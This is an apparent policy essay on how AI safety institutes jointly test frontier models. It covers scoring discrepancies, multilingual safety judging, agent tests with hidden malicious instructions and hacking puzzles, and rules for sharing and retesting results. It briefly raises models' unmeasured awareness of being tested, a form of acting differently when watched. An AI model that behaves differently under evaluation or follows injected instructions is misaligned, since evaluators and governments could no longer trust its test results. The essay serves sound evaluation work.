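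Even within this narrow scope, the members don't say which steps an evaluator with little money should take first, or whether it is good practice to use a version of a test that needs less computing. Nobody yet knows how to measure a model's awareness of being tested if the model doesn't mention it. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members' next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

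### What happened when institutes tested the same models

The network has published three joint tests. They were mainly meant to compare methods, so their scores are weak evidence about how safe any model is.

| Joint test | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October to November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 14, on one of the three benchmarks |
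| Multilingual test, 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Handling requests about crime, privacy and copyright, and attempted jailbreaks | 10 |
| Agent test, 2025: fraud and leaks | Two unnamed models | Using tools without helping a fraudster or leaking private data | 9 |
| Agent test, 2025: hacking | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking puzzles from two collections | Not compared |

In the pilot, the British, American and Singaporean institutes gave Llama the same maths test. Singapore's first score was 89.9 percent, compared with 94.8 for the UK and 96.4 for the US. All three had shown the model eight worked examples, and the US and Singapore had used the same eight. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the teams exchanged code and logs to find the cause. They had used different software to pick the final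 answer out of the model's text and set different limits on how much it could write. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

On the reading test, the model scored 73.3 in the UK's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US's. The scores differed because the teams had given the model different amounts of help, not because any score was a mistake. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving the instructions it gave.

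For the multilingual test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human reviewers found an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. The AI judge's ratings differed from the human reviewers' on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. Most often, they differed because the model had given a warning and then helped anyway, and the AI judge had rated the answer acceptable because of the warning.

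Some prompts didn't work under another country's law. Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't test for copyright violations in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016.

In the agent test, both models resisted malicious instructions hidden in otherwise harmless tasks better in Farsi than in English. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Canadian reviewers suspected the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A government that saw only the scores might have wrongly concluded that the models had better safeguards in Farsi.

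AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests, changing one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles affected the results most. One model solved about 68 percent of one collection and 11 percent of the other, though both are supposed to measure hacking skill. Making the models' output more random lowered one model's performance but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the computing budget added almost no successes, but AISI and Irregular later found that newer models did benefit from larger budgets. A budget limit that barely affects one model's results may therefore lower another's.

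Faults in the test environment, rather than the models, may have caused some failures. Seah and colleagues found signs of these faults, such as a missing file, in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts at one of the collections and 40 percent of the other model's. On one puzzle, a wrong file name in the instructions directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

Ten members took part in at least one of these tests, but fewer ran the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed each member's documented role and found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the tests. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them. The automated judges in that test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyans were well placed to spot errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring. The study relies on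 published documents, which may leave out some work, and Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles.

### An illustration: 30 passes against 24

The numbers in this example are invented. A British tester and a Canadian tester each run 50 different tasks from the same pool on what they believe is the same model. The model passes 30 of the British tester's tasks (60 percent) and 24 of the Canadian tester's (48 percent).

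The gap is 12 percentage points, but each tester may have drawn unusually easy or hard tasks. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is the square root of (0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) + (0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 50), or about 9.9 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about −7 to +31 points. Because the interval includes zero, the gap may be due to chance.

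The testers would need about 270 tasks each to have an 80 percent chance (80 percent statistical power) of detecting a true gap of 12 points.

The testers could learn more from the same number of tasks if they both ran the same 50. Suppose the scores were still 30 and 24, with the model passing the same 24 tasks for both testers and six more for the British one. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way only about 3 percent of the time, so chance would be a much less likely explanation for the difference.

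Now suppose the testers each run 270 different tasks and get 60 and 48 percent again. The interval is now about +4 to +20, so the gap is probably real. But it may come from the way they ran the tests:

- **Prompts.** In the pilot's reading test, the gap between the British and American scores was more than 9 points, while the stated errors were below half a point.
- **Tools.** When the institutes took away the tool for running Python in the agent test, the models often found ways round the problem. On one collection of puzzles, their computing use rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. Under a tight budget, many of those attempts would have failed.
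- **Time limits.** In the invented example, the Canadian tester records about 130 passes and the British tester 162. If the Canadian tester's time limit cut off 32 attempts that would have succeeded, it explains the whole gap.
- **Model version.** The developer may have updated the model or its filter between the tests, or one tester may have used a host that compressed it.

Running more tasks would only measure these differences more precisely. The testers should exchange logs, as the institutes did in 2024, and then rerun some of the same tasks, changing one setting at a time.

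### What a private report needs to count abroad

A private provider has more difficulty than an institute in getting its results used abroad, because foreign officials may never have heard of it. For example, a Canadian ministry might want to use a British firm's test of a model's hacking skills but not know the firm.

The firm and the ministry first need to agree on what a report should contain. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AI institute in Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. Almost every score should come with a confidence interval. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the interval runs from 74 to 89 percent, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

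The criteria should also separate findings that hold anywhere from those that depend on local conditions. A model that can break into a network in London can probably break into a similar one in Ottawa. But the result of a test of whether it refuses illegal requests may depend on local law and language, so the ministry should ask for that test to be repeated.

The ministry also needs a reason to believe the firm is competent. Accreditation that both countries recognise would help, but it rarely covers tests of dangerous capabilities. The network could run a proficiency test in all ten members' territories, asking firms to find hidden faults as suggested earlier, and publish which firms passed.

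Finally, the firm needs a secure way to send what it can't publish, such as jailbreak methods. ISED suggests sharing these under controls with trusted bodies, including the network's members.

A private evaluator can send its full report to institutes in other countries only if its contract with the developer allows it. The developer could agree at the start to a named list of institutes, so that it wouldn't have to negotiate with each country separately. It may still refuse to include a government that it doesn't trust with its secrets.

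### How much to accept without retesting

Countries will withhold some results from one another for national security reasons. Only four of the network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the UK and the US) also belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Herbie Bradley told CEPA that this alliance underpins a "very robust" partnership between AISI and the US government, but the White House interrupted AISI's early access to American models this autumn. Bradley can imagine governments sharing warnings about catastrophic risks even with China. But accepting another country's assurance that a model is safe, without seeing the classified evidence, takes much more trust than heeding a warning to be careful.

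The Common Criteria scheme for security products has similar limits. About 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, but since 2014 they have generally done so only for less thorough evaluations. Governments would probably be at least as cautious about frontier models, especially if the institute that cleared a model also had a duty to promote its country's industry.

There is also a good scientific reason to keep repeating tests. If the other members had accepted Singapore's first maths score in 2024, nobody would have had a reason to look for the error. The institutes found it because three of them had run the same test.

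A sensible compromise is to treat AI test results as OECD countries treat chemical data. One institute or private provider would run the full test, and other governments would accept the data after repeating a sample, then reach their own conclusions. If one of ten countries ran the full test and the other nine each repeated a tenth of it, the developer would have to support the equivalent of 1.9 full tests instead of ten.

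A tenth of the questions should be enough to catch a mistake like Singapore's. For the maths benchmark, which has about 1,300 questions, that is about 130. An error of 6.3 percentage points would appear as roughly eight answers that two testers marked differently, with the same tester marking nearly all of them wrong.

Repeating a sample won't show that the test itself is a poor measure of the danger. For biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, at least one other institute should design its own test, even though this costs more and makes the scores harder to compare.

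Members also need to be able to run the samples themselves. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test get direct access to the model, lead part of the work and have the right to publish its findings. Without its own access and computing power, an institute such as Kenya's would have to accept the lead institute's result without checking it.
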